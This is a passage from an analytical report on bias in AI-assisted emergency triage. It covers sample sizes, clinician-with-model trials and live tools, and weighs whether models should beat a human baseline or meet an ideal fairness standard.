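n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

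n = 7.84 × (0.148 + 0.182) / 0.06² ≈ 720

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor of 2.80 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference while keeping the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Young and Matthews used the same factor to work out the smallest differences that their pain audit could detect.

The nurse experiment had 721 ratings, about 240 for each group of actors, so it could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

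The formula assumes that every rating is independent, but ratings from the same nurse are correlated because a cautious nurse is cautious about every patient. If each nurse gives four ratings with a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1, to about 935 per group. This increase applies when each nurse sees patients from only one group. If each nurse sees patients from both, much of the effect of a nurse's caution cancels out when the groups are compared.

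With only four cases, one unusual case or actor can shift the result, however many nurses watch the films.

The human-baseline standard requires still more ratings, because the auditor has to show that the model's gap is smaller than the nurses'. If the nurses' true gap is 6 points and the model's is exactly 3, the auditor must measure the nurses' gap precisely enough to distinguish it from 3. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of ratings needed, to about 2,900 per group. If each nurse rated 20 cases, a study of two groups would need about 290 nurses, or more after allowing for clustering.

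Few hospitals have that many triage nurses, and many of those invited would probably decline. Collecting responses from a model is much easier. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 responses from commercial services.

### What a sound comparison would involve

Suppose several hospitals want to know whether a triage model is less biased than their nurses. They could start by writing cases based on their own visits, with the same mix of complaints and difficulty. They would then ask a panel to agree on the correct ESI level for each case without knowing the patient's race or sex. They would leave out cases in which the patient's identity should affect the level.

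The cases should be new, because published ones may be in a model's training data. Young and Matthews point out that if a model has memorized an answer, its response could depend less on the patient. Any study that reuses famous experiments has this problem, since the model might look fair on those cases and not on others.

Nurses and the model should get the same material, so that a difference between their gaps can't come from differences in the cue. A written triage note would work, though it makes the nurses' task less realistic. Both should answer by choosing one ESI level, and the model should be allowed to decline only if the nurses are too.

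Each nurse should see only one version of a case, chosen at random, and patients from every group across the full set of cases. The researchers should run the model many times on every version, in the exact setup the hospitals plan to use. They should then average the repeated runs within each case, so that 100 runs of one case don't count as 100 cases.

Working conditions also matter because a calm setting may reduce the nurses' bias and make the model look worse by comparison. Researchers in other areas of AI often don't report such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the human participants.

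*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers much of what readers would need to know about a comparison between clinicians and models. It calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also calls for details of the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. A triage study should also report how many participants currently work in triage.

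Finally, the hospitals need to decide before the study how much worse than the nurses the model may be. Suppose they set this margin at 2 percentage points. They collect 720 nurse ratings per group and find a gap of 6 points, while the model's gap is 3 points, measured about as precisely as in the 1,000-pair example. The model's gap is 3 points smaller, with a plausible range from 7.7 points smaller to 1.7 points larger. The hospitals could conclude that the model is not more than 2 points worse than their nurses, but not yet that it is less biased.

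This calculation works only if both gaps favor the same group. If the nurses' undertriage rate were 6 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, and the model's were 6 points higher for White patients, subtraction would make the model look 12 points better even though its bias was just as large. The hospitals should compare the sizes of the gaps and also report each group's undertriage rate.

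## Trials of clinicians working with a model

Most triage models advise a nurse, who can follow or ignore the advice. A hospital considering buying one therefore needs to compare care with and without the model. In the experiments so far, reasonably accurate advice made clinicians more accurate, but its effect on gaps between patient groups was harder to predict. Such advice left one gap almost unchanged and widened another, while deliberately biased advice created a gap where researchers had detected none.

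### GPT-4 and the chest-pain videos

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed each of 50 US physicians a film of a patient with chest pain, either a White man or a Black woman. Centola and colleagues had used the same films. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. For two questions they all read the same prepared advice, and for the other two they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

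With the advice, the average score rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the White man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The gap between the two groups barely changed, from 16 percentage points to 15.

Goh and colleagues conclude that the model improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. But physicians who used it still did much worse for the White man than for the woman, so care with the model falls short of the ideal standard, as care without it did. Whether the gap grew depends on how we measure it. With the model's advice, the error rate fell from 53% to 35% for the man and from 37% to 20% for the woman. The difference between the two rates barely changed, from 16 to 15 percentage points, but their ratio grew from 1.4 to 1.75.

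Some of the improvement may not be due to GPT-4. No group of physicians reconsidered their answers without advice, so we don't know how much a second look alone would have helped. GPT-4 also worked from a typed summary that described a subtle abnormality in the heart tracing, which the physicians had to spot for themselves. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

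### A baseline that changed direction

In the earlier experiment, clinicians made the right referral more often for the White man. In the new trial, physicians did better with the Black woman before they saw any advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that bias in medical decisions is not consistent.

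The two studies also scored different things. The earlier study found a gap in a single decision, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. In the new trial, only six of the 50 physicians (12%) got that question right at first. The groups' scores differed by 0.62 questions on average, and even if all six had seen the Black woman, that question would account for at most 0.24 of the difference. Most of the reversed gap must have come from the questions about risk and treatment.

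The same two films produced a gap against the Black woman in one study and in her favor in the other. A hospital that took its human baseline from the first study would want a model that corrected undertreatment of Black women, while a hospital that used the second would want the opposite correction. Measuring clinicians with and without the model in the same trial is safer, because the baseline then comes from the same people and cases.

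The trial was also small. By the formula in the previous section, a trial with 25 physicians per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 40 points or more on a yes-or-no question that half of them get right. The four-question score is more precise, but the published p-value for the overall improvement implies that the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' improvements could be as large as 13 points. The trial therefore can't rule out that GPT-4 widened or narrowed the gap between the groups by ten points.

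The result may not hold for other versions of the model, either. Goh and colleagues found that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended that this patient have a stress test within two to three days instead of going to the emergency department.

### What happens when the advice is biased

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with deliberately biased models. In their study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed real cases of acute respiratory failure (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Some of the advice they received came from a reasonably accurate model, and the rest came from the biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

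Without advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.9% with the standard model and fell to 61.7% with the biased ones. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The map could have exposed a biased model by highlighting something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Clinicians who saw it alongside biased advice were right 63.9% of the time, a small improvement that could be due to chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be biased by patient demographics.

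The biased advice did about four times as much harm as the standard advice did good. If the same effects held in practice, a model without explanations would make clinicians less accurate overall once its advice was biased in more than about a fifth of cases:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%

Average accuracy can hide the harm done when a model's advice is biased for only a small share of patients. Suppose the advice is biased only for patients aged 80 or over, who make up 10% of cases. Clinicians' average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, even though their accuracy for these patients would fall by 11.3 points.

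The biases in this experiment were probably cruder than those in a product a hospital would buy, and the main results concern accuracy, not gaps between patients of different races or sexes. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, measured such gaps directly. They asked 438 clinicians to read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decide whether to send medical help or the police. They told the clinicians to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

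Some clinicians got no advice. Others got advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or medical help, or a flag that appeared when the model detected a risk of violence. The table gives clinicians' odds of calling the police for Black men relative to White men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention.

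| Advice | Black men | Muslim men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Recommendation from the biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Flag from the biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two odds ratios in the middle row differ significantly from 1. The 516 non-experts in the study showed the same pattern, so clinical training gave little protection.

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment. For race, though, the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance. There is much better evidence that the wording changed how often clinicians followed the advice. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it didn't, while its flags had no detectable effect.

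Softer wording may also weaken good advice. With the unbiased model, recommendations to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while flags multiplied them by only 1.57. A triage tool could likewise be designed to tell a nurse to assign level 2 or only to warn that the patient is at high risk.

As far as the experiment could measure, these clinicians were close to the ideal standard before they had a model. The researchers point out that stating a man's race may provoke less bias than a name, voice or picture.

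### A fair model that widened a gap

A model can make a gap worse without being biased itself. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries. The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases, listed up to three possible diagnoses, and then saw a model's suggestion. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

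Without the model's help, dermatologists and primary care physicians were both less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The model named the right disease 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. On the eight main diseases in the experiment, its suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36%, and that of primary care physicians' from 13% to 22%.

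But the gap between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points among primary care physicians, from about three points to roughly eight. It did not grow significantly among dermatologists. If about a third of the images showed dark skin, as the nearly even spread across six skin types implies, the suggestions improved primary care physicians' accuracy by roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin. Patients with dark skin would still be better off with the model, but they would gain less than patients with light skin.

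Groh and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the difference between the two types of physician. The model may have prompted physicians to consider diseases they could not rule out, and generalists may know less about what can be ruled out on dark skin. An audit of the model alone would have found no concerning gap.

The design of the screen also affected accuracy. Reversing the order of the three buttons, so that the option to change the leading diagnosis came last, lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses made with the model by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary care physicians. A hospital therefore needs to test the model with the screen its staff will use.

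### Selective acceptance of advice

The same thing could happen in triage if nurses accept a model's warnings more readily for some patients than for others. Suppose nurses miss 10% of urgent White patients and 16% of urgent Black patients. A model flags 75% of urgent patients in each group, including 75% of those the nurses miss, and nurses use its warnings only to make a patient's level more urgent. The share of urgent patients still missed is

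missed with the model = e × (1 − 0.75 × a)

where e is the share that nurses miss on their own and a is the share of the model's warnings about those patients that they accept.

| Warnings accepted, White patients | Warnings accepted, Black patients | White patients missed | Black patients missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | No model | 10% | 16% | 6 |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 6.4% | 2.4 |
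| 80% | 50% | 4% | 10% | 6 |
| 80% | 40% | 4% | 11.2% | 7.2 |

If nurses accept warnings equally often for both groups, the gap shrinks by more than half, because the nurses were already missing more Black patients. The gap widens if the acceptance rate for Black patients is less than 10/16, or 62.5%, of the rate for White patients. The model is the same in every row and has no gap of its own, so it would pass both standards if an auditor tested it without the nurses.

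Nurses might well accept a model's advice more readily for some patients than for others. A nurse who undertriages a patient because she doubts his account of his pain may also doubt the model's warning about him. Leaving race out of the model's inputs would not prevent this, because nurses can see the patient. But if nurses knew they tended to undertriage certain patients and took warnings about them more seriously, even a mediocre model could narrow the gap in triage.

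### Withholding poor predictions

One proposed remedy for a model's bad advice is to hide it from clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center with emergency records from there and from Boston. One model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. A second model, the auditor, was meant to flag predictions that were probably wrong or highly uncertain, so that the simulated clinician would not see them.

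The researchers used clinicians' actual triage levels but simulated their responses to the model. The simulated clinicians always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took several medications, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. They accepted 20% of other warnings, and never made a level less urgent. The researchers based these rules partly on evidence that clinicians accept alerts more often for older patients and those with more medications and illnesses.

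The table shows how well each approach ranked patients. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every patient who died or needed intensive care ranked above every patient who didn't.

| Approach | Vanderbilt | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Triage levels from clinicians alone | 0.772 | 0.804 |
| Model alone | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Clinicians shown every prediction | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| Clinicians with some predictions withheld | 0.773 to 0.784 | 0.806 to 0.811 |

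The simulated clinicians captured only a quarter of the model's advantage at Vanderbilt and less than half in Boston, and withholding predictions reduced both shares further. This fits *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, which found that on average people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone.

Withholding some of the model's predictions helped more with another decision, whether to send a patient home, which clinicians made better than the model did. At Vanderbilt, clinicians scored 0.905 alone, 0.814 when they saw every prediction, and between 0.905 and 0.914 when some predictions were withheld.

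Brown and colleagues also measured fairness. For race, age and sex, they averaged the gaps in correct warnings and false alarms, then added the three results together. When the model was better than the clinicians, at least one form of withholding advice performed better than clinicians working alone without making care less fair. However, a smaller gap by age could hide a larger one by race in the combined score. The auditor could also withhold advice more often for one group, depriving that group of the model's benefits, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

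The simulation can't show whether real nurses accept advice differently by race, because its rules don't include race. But the rules suggest how a racial gap could arise even if nurses paid no attention to race. In the seven departments that Joseph and colleagues studied, White patients tended to be older than Black patients, so nurses who trusted warnings more for older patients would accept more of them for White patients.

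### Triage support in live use

Hospitals already use triage models, but very little published evidence shows how they affect gaps between patient groups. The most relevant report, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), covers the use of TriageGO, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins, at several sites. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, the share of high-severity cases that triage correctly identified rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients. Nurses reviewed the model's advice before choosing the final triage level.

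If those figures are right, they are the best evidence so far that a model can narrow a racial gap in real triage. But they come from a secondhand account, and we would also need to know how overtriage changed in each group. Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, the company that sells TriageGO, and two of them led the data analysis, so the result needs independent confirmation.

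Another tool, KATE, is spreading without comparable evidence in its favor. *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that KATE expanded to seven emergency departments in Massachusetts after a pilot that began in 2023. The expansion shows that a health system found the tool useful, but not which patients benefited.

Recent reviews confirm that the evidence is thin. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, examined 27 studies of AI and remote triage and described the findings on equity as projections that depend on assumptions rather than observed outcomes. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four studies of tools in real use, and all the tools were based on fixed rules. None of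 the four studies compared accuracy between patient groups, although three recorded patients' age and sex and one recorded race.

A hospital system could fill this gap by randomly switching a tool on for some shifts and off for others. The trial would have to be large. Suppose the tool cut undertriage from 10% to 6% among urgent White patients and from 16% to 9% among urgent Black patients, reducing the difference from 6 points to 3. To detect that change reliably, the researchers would need about 3,200 urgent patients of each race with the tool and the same number without it, or nearly 13,000 in all. They would need more if patients on the same shift tend to get similar treatment. That is far more than an experiment with filmed patients could manage, but feasible for a large hospital system. If nurses also recorded their own triage level before seeing the tool's advice, the researchers could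 check whether nurses accepted the advice equally often for each group.

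## Arguments for the human baseline and for the ideal

Suppose a trial with 13,000 patients showed that a triage tool cut the gap in undertriage between Black and White patients from 6 percentage points to 3. The tool would pass the human-baseline standard but fail the ideal standard. More data can't settle which standard to use, because that depends on what a hospital owes its patients.

### The case for the human baseline

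The argument for comparing a model with clinicians runs as follows.

1. A model replaces or advises clinicians who already make the decision. If a hospital rejects the model, they will carry on as before.
2. Patients would face less bias with the model than they do now.
3. A hospital should not leave its patients worse off when it has a better option.
4. The hospital should therefore use the model, even if the model is still biased.

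The argument's second premise has to cover accuracy as well as bias, because less bias doesn't always make patients better off. In the opening example, model B removed the nurses' gap but missed more patients in total.

With that change, the argument is strong. A model can violate a fairness measure without making final outcomes worse than they were before (*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, 2019). Accuracy alone can also help the groups that now fare worst. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes an analysis of decisions in New York about whom to jail before trial. Using an algorithm to rank defendants by risk could in principle have let judges jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most.

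*The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to a case from Singapore, in which a model checked retinal photographs for eye damage from diabetes. The model caught 100% of the cases that needed a specialist among Chinese patients, 99.3% among Indian patients and 97.1% among Malay patients. Malay patients already seemed underserved, making up at least 20% of the country's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists.

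The model's effect on that disparity depends on the disparity's cause. If it came entirely from the people who grade the photographs, they would have to be catching only about a third of Malay patients' cases, and the model would raise that to 97%. If it came entirely from fewer Malay patients attending screening, the model would leave it in place, and the model's slightly lower accuracy would reduce the Malay share of referrals to about 7.1%. Muyskens and colleagues doubt that the graders are the cause, because the photographs are anonymous. They still favor using the model because more Malay patients would get specialist care than before.

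That claim is less certain than it seems. They compare the model's 97% with a human rate that can be as low as 90%, but they also describe the model and the graders as about equally good at catching cases. If the graders already catch 97% of cases among Malay patients, the model would benefit those patients only by making screening cheaper and faster.

### Objections to the human baseline

Critics can reply that an existing wrong does not justify committing a smaller one. A hospital that installs model A knows the model will miss 12 of every 100 urgent Black patients but only 8 of every 100 urgent White patients. On this view, the hospital has chosen that gap, whereas it inherited the nurses' gap. The usual answer is that once the hospital has measured the nurses' gap and could reduce it, keeping it is also a choice.

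This answer works better for groups than for individuals. Model A misses 12 Black patients where the nurses miss 16, but the 12 may not be among the 16. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the model catches the 16 patients the nurses would have missed but misses 12 whom the nurses would have caught, despite the better average. The hospital could protect many of those 12 by letting nurses raise the model's level but not lower it, though this would cause more false alarms.

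Muyskens and colleagues also consider the objection that using a biased tool expresses disrespect for the group it serves worse. They doubt this is true of a tool that helps more of the group get diagnosed, and add that using pulse oximeters would be just as disrespectful. A critic could reply that tolerating inaccurate oximeters is disrespectful too.

Another objection is that human bias is hard to measure, as the comparisons on shared cases showed, so a vendor could cite whichever study found the most bias among nurses. A hospital can address this by requiring the vendor to prove its case with evidence from the hospital's own patients. *Differential Parity* (2021) offers a formal measure of how fair one set of decisions is relative to another, with methods for cases where the two sets cover different people. But a relative measure can't reveal a bias that both sets share, and a model trained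 on nurses' decisions may well share the nurses' bias.

The human baseline may also remove the pressure to improve. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* warns that developers who train models to predict clinicians' decisions limit those models to clinicians' current performance. A purchasing rule that only requires a model to be less biased than clinicians can also discourage improvement. If the nurses have a 6-point gap, a vendor whose model has a 4-point gap gains nothing under the rule by reducing it to 2.

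The size of this risk depends on how long the improvement takes. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 urgent patients of each race a year. At the rates in the opening example, the nurses miss 260 of these patients and model A misses 200. A fairer version would miss 160, with 80 in each group. Suppose also that rejecting model A would push the vendor to deliver the fairer version in two years.

Extra patients missed while waiting with the nurses: 2 × (260 − 160) = 200

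Extra patients missed each year with model A: 200 − 160 = 40

Break-even point: 200 / 40 = 5 years

Adopting model A is better unless it delays the fairer version beyond year five, or beyond year four if we count only Black patients. The objection therefore holds only if accepting a flawed model slows progress by years. A hospital could try to prevent such a delay by writing a deadline for the next version into the contract.

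### Whose baseline

"Clinicians" could mean a hospital's own nurses, the average nurse or the best ones. Suppose the nurses at three hospitals have gaps of 2, 6 and 10 points, and a model has a gap of 4 points at all three.

| Baseline | Hospital with a 2-point gap | Hospital with a 6-point gap | Hospital with a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own nurses | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Average (6 points) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
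| Best (2 points) | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The argument for the human baseline supports only the first row, because it depends on what would happen to these patients without the model. Using the average as the baseline would double the gap at the best hospital. Using the best hospital as the baseline would leave patients at the other two with gaps of 6 and 10 points, to uphold a standard their own nurses don't meet.

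The drawback of a local baseline is that it sets the lowest standard at the most biased hospital, where a model with a 9-point gap would pass. One compromise is to use the local baseline to decide whether to adopt a model, and the performance of the best clinicians as a target for improving it.

A model should be compared with other ways to improve care as well as with current care. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, showing clinicians their peers' estimates nearly doubled correct referrals for the Black woman. If a hospital could get a similar improvement from its nurses at a similar cost, the model should have to do better than the nurses would with that improvement. When a model only advises, the hospital also has to consider how nurses use its advice. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to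 adjust an algorithm's risk estimate upward for Black defendants.

### The case for the ideal

The argument for the ideal starts from what patients can claim.

1. Hospitals owe the same care to patients with the same medical need, whatever their race or sex.
2. Clinicians' failure to provide it doesn't reduce what hospitals owe.
3. Developers can test and change software more easily than hospitals can test and change people.
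4. Developers and hospitals should therefore remove every unjustified difference from a model, and not stop once it is less biased than the clinicians.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. Kleinberg and colleagues give the best defense of the third, at least as far as testing goes. People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. But with an algorithm, investigators can run a counterfactual audit and check what its designers trained it to predict, and on which data. Obermeyer and colleagues used this kind of check to trace the bias in the care-program model to its use of costs.

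People can also be examined, through testimony and tests for bias, but *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes this as almost certainly more costly than examining a model.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that these advantages depend on organizations storing the training data and every other component of an algorithm, and that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Commercial language models only partly meet this condition. A hospital can rerun cases as often as it likes, but it usually can't inspect the training data, and the developer may never have given the model an explicit triage objective to examine.

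Models are also harder to fix than the third premise implies. In *EQUITRIAGE*, a fairness instruction that helped one model created a new bias in another. Retraining worked better in the audit of children's triage. Still, the evidence that software is easier to test than people is much stronger than the evidence that it is easy to fix.

### Objections to the ideal

One objection is that the ideals conflict, since a model generally can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration across groups. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, respond with a distinction from political philosophy. In ideal theory, one measures how far reality falls short of a perfectly just world, while in non-ideal theory, one starts from a particular injustice and works out what causes it and who should correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most fairness metrics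 are small-scale versions of ideal theory.

On their reading, fairness is still possible despite the mathematical conflict, but the conflict means that someone who controls only a model's predictions can't remove every disparity that an unjust society has produced, and so needs a reason to put one ahead of another. In triage, delays do the most damage to urgent patients, so a gap in missed urgent cases probably matters more than a gap in calibration.

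Fazelpour and Lipton also warn that closing a gap without understanding its cause can do harm. They describe a test on graduate admissions in computer science. The algorithm could not use gender but had to favor men and women equally overall, so it favored applicants in subfields that attract more women, and women in male-dominated subfields did worse. Similarly, a triage model that had to put equal shares of Black and White patients in the urgent levels, without using race, might upgrade complaints that are more common among Black patients. A Black patient with a different complaint could then move back in the queue.

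The ideal requires that otherwise identical Black and White patients have the same chance of an urgent level, which a model can provide even if its answers vary randomly. Critics can also object that this variation makes exact equality impossible, since a model that changes 8% of its answers on unchanged prompts will sometimes give two such patients different levels. The ideal doesn't require every pair of answers to match.

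Auditors still have to choose a margin, and they could base it on the harm it allows. At a hospital that sees 2,000 Black patients who need urgent care each year, a margin of one percentage point would allow up to 20 more of them to be missed.

The most damaging objection is that a model can reach equality by serving everyone worse. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts. No group does worse than another, yet many prisoners have a legitimate complaint, because what they deserved doesn't depend on what others got. A fairness metric that only compares groups can't detect this unfairness. Model B has the same flaw, since an urgent patient it misses is no better off because it misses equally many in the other group.

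Defenders of the ideal can answer that it requires every urgent patient to get an urgent level, not just equal error across groups. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that with imperfect systems, we should care about both the ideal distribution and who bears the departures from it. In triage, each missed urgent patient is a departure, and fairness concerns how those misses are distributed across groups. The total number of misses matters separately. This answer preserves the ideal only by giving up the claim that a zero gap between groups is enough.

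Companies have an incentive to ignore that qualification. According to Fazelpour and Lipton, the hiring company Pymetrics used a single parity metric to support a claim that its system was free of gender and ethnic bias. They worry that such certificates protect companies from criticism without solving the problem.

### Whether machines should face a higher standard

The ideal standard is stricter than the one hospitals currently apply to nurses. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to a similar double standard about explanations. Some regulators want to see a model's inner workings, but people can't describe their own, and the reasons they give after the fact may not be the real ones. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on the stakes of the decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

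In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as models, but denies that both should therefore be held to the same standard. Hill argues that human failings are familiar and fairly uniform, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in new and better-hidden ways.

Fairness instructions have unpredictable effects, which gives Hill some support. But two experiments with the same chest-pain films produced conflicting results, which suggests that human bias is less stable than Hill assumes.

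Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for AI that becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They think a higher standard would probably be justified then, because apart from efficiency there would be little reason to use the AI otherwise. The same reasoning supports asking more of a triage model wherever more is feasible. A gap that a developer could remove with a month of retraining is harder to excuse than one that a hospital could reduce only by changing the habits of hundreds of nurses. This is a good argument for making developers improve a model, but a much weaker one for continuing to rely on nurses whose gap is larger in the meantime.

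### When many hospitals share one model

A nurse's mistakes affect the patients in one department, while hundreds of hospitals can use the same model. Suppose that clinicians at two hospitals each undertriage 20% of urgent patients, and that their errors are independent. The chance that both hospitals fail a patient who tries one and then the other is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If both hospitals use one model that always misses the same 20% of patients, the chance that both miss a given patient is 20%. Sharing the model doesn't change the average number of mistakes per visit, but the mistakes all fall on the same people.

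A less biased model can also do more harm to one group when hospitals share it. In the next example, the clinicians' errors are again independent, and the model makes the same errors at both hospitals.

| | White patients | Black patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, missed on one visit | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Shared model, missed on one visit | 20% | 23% | 3 |
| Clinicians, missed at both hospitals | 4% | 6.25% | 2.25 |
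| Shared model, missed at both hospitals | 20% | 23% | 3 |

The model has a smaller gap than the clinicians on a single visit, so it passes the human-baseline standard, but its gap is larger than theirs among patients whom both hospitals miss.

These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because clinicians' errors are not independent. Suppose clinicians never miss the half of urgent patients who have clear symptoms, and miss 40% of the rest. The average is still 20%, but 8% of urgent patients would be missed at both hospitals instead of 4%. Nurses also share rules and equipment, such as the ESI and oximeters that are less accurate on darker skin, so nurses at different hospitals may make the same mistake about the same patient. A model may also not repeat its mistake, because its output may vary from run to run and the patient may look sicker on the second visit.

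*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) names Creel and Hellman (2022) among the writers who warn about uniform decisions. Applicants rejected by one employer for an arbitrary reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same arbitrary rule, they can't get work at all. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. The worry goes beyond bias against groups, because the rule might satisfy every standard fairness metric and still reject the same people everywhere.

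In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) call this pattern outcome homogenization. They found that training systems on the same data reliably increased it, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss much of the problem. Their results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

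Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can reduce overall welfare even when it is more accurate than the separate judgments it replaces. But their work concerns choices such as hiring, where employers compete for the same applicants. Hospitals don't compete for the most urgent patients, so the result may not carry over to triage.

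*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* expresses doubt that a single algorithm makes it more likely that people will be excluded everywhere. It argues that an "ensemble", which combines many algorithms into one, can do at least as well as using them separately. The benefit depends on how the ensemble works and on whether its members make different mistakes. For example, if three models are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

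Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Buying models from different companies may not help much either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. Neither study tested triage, but hospitals shouldn't assume that two vendors' models will make mistakes on different patients.

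An ensemble could choose one of its models at random for each visit. Suppose two models each miss 20% of urgent patients, with no overlap. If two hospitals used the same model, both would miss the same 20% of urgent patients. If each hospital chose between the two models at random, the 40% of patients whom one model misses would each have a one-in-four chance of being missed at both hospitals, so only 10% of urgent patients would be missed at both. Each hospital would still miss 20% on average.

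Scale also has advantages, because a developer who finds a bias in a shared model can correct it everywhere at once, although a bad update would spread just as quickly. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that an algorithm's reach justifies a special standard for machines, since some officials' decisions affect millions of people. But they also hold that higher stakes call for stricter standards, which implies that a model used in 500 hospitals needs a stricter test than a model used in one.

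### Combining the standards

The two standards can be combined, for example in a rule that lets a hospital use a model if no group is worse off than under current care and the model is the least biased version its developer could reasonably achieve. Muyskens and colleagues propose a similar rule, which would permit a biased model if it reduces the influence of bias, "and/or" if its benefits are significant and every group shares in them, even unevenly.

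The table applies these rules to models A and B from the opening example and to a new model C. The parentheses give the number of urgent White patients, then urgent Black patients, that each model misses out of 100 in each group. The nurses miss 10 White patients and 16 Black patients.

| Rule | Model A (8 and 12) | Model B (14 and 14) | Model C (4 and 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail |
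| Ideal, as equal error rates | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Muyskens and colleagues | Pass | Pass, read literally | Pass |
| No group worse off | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No group worse off, and least biased version achievable | Depends on the alternatives | Fail | Depends on the alternatives |

Model B catches two more Black patients than the nurses do, but it fails the combined rule because it misses four more White patients. This result seems right, although someone who gives extra weight to the group that now fares worse could disagree. To prefer Model B, they would have to give each additional Black patient caught more than twice the weight of each additional White patient missed.

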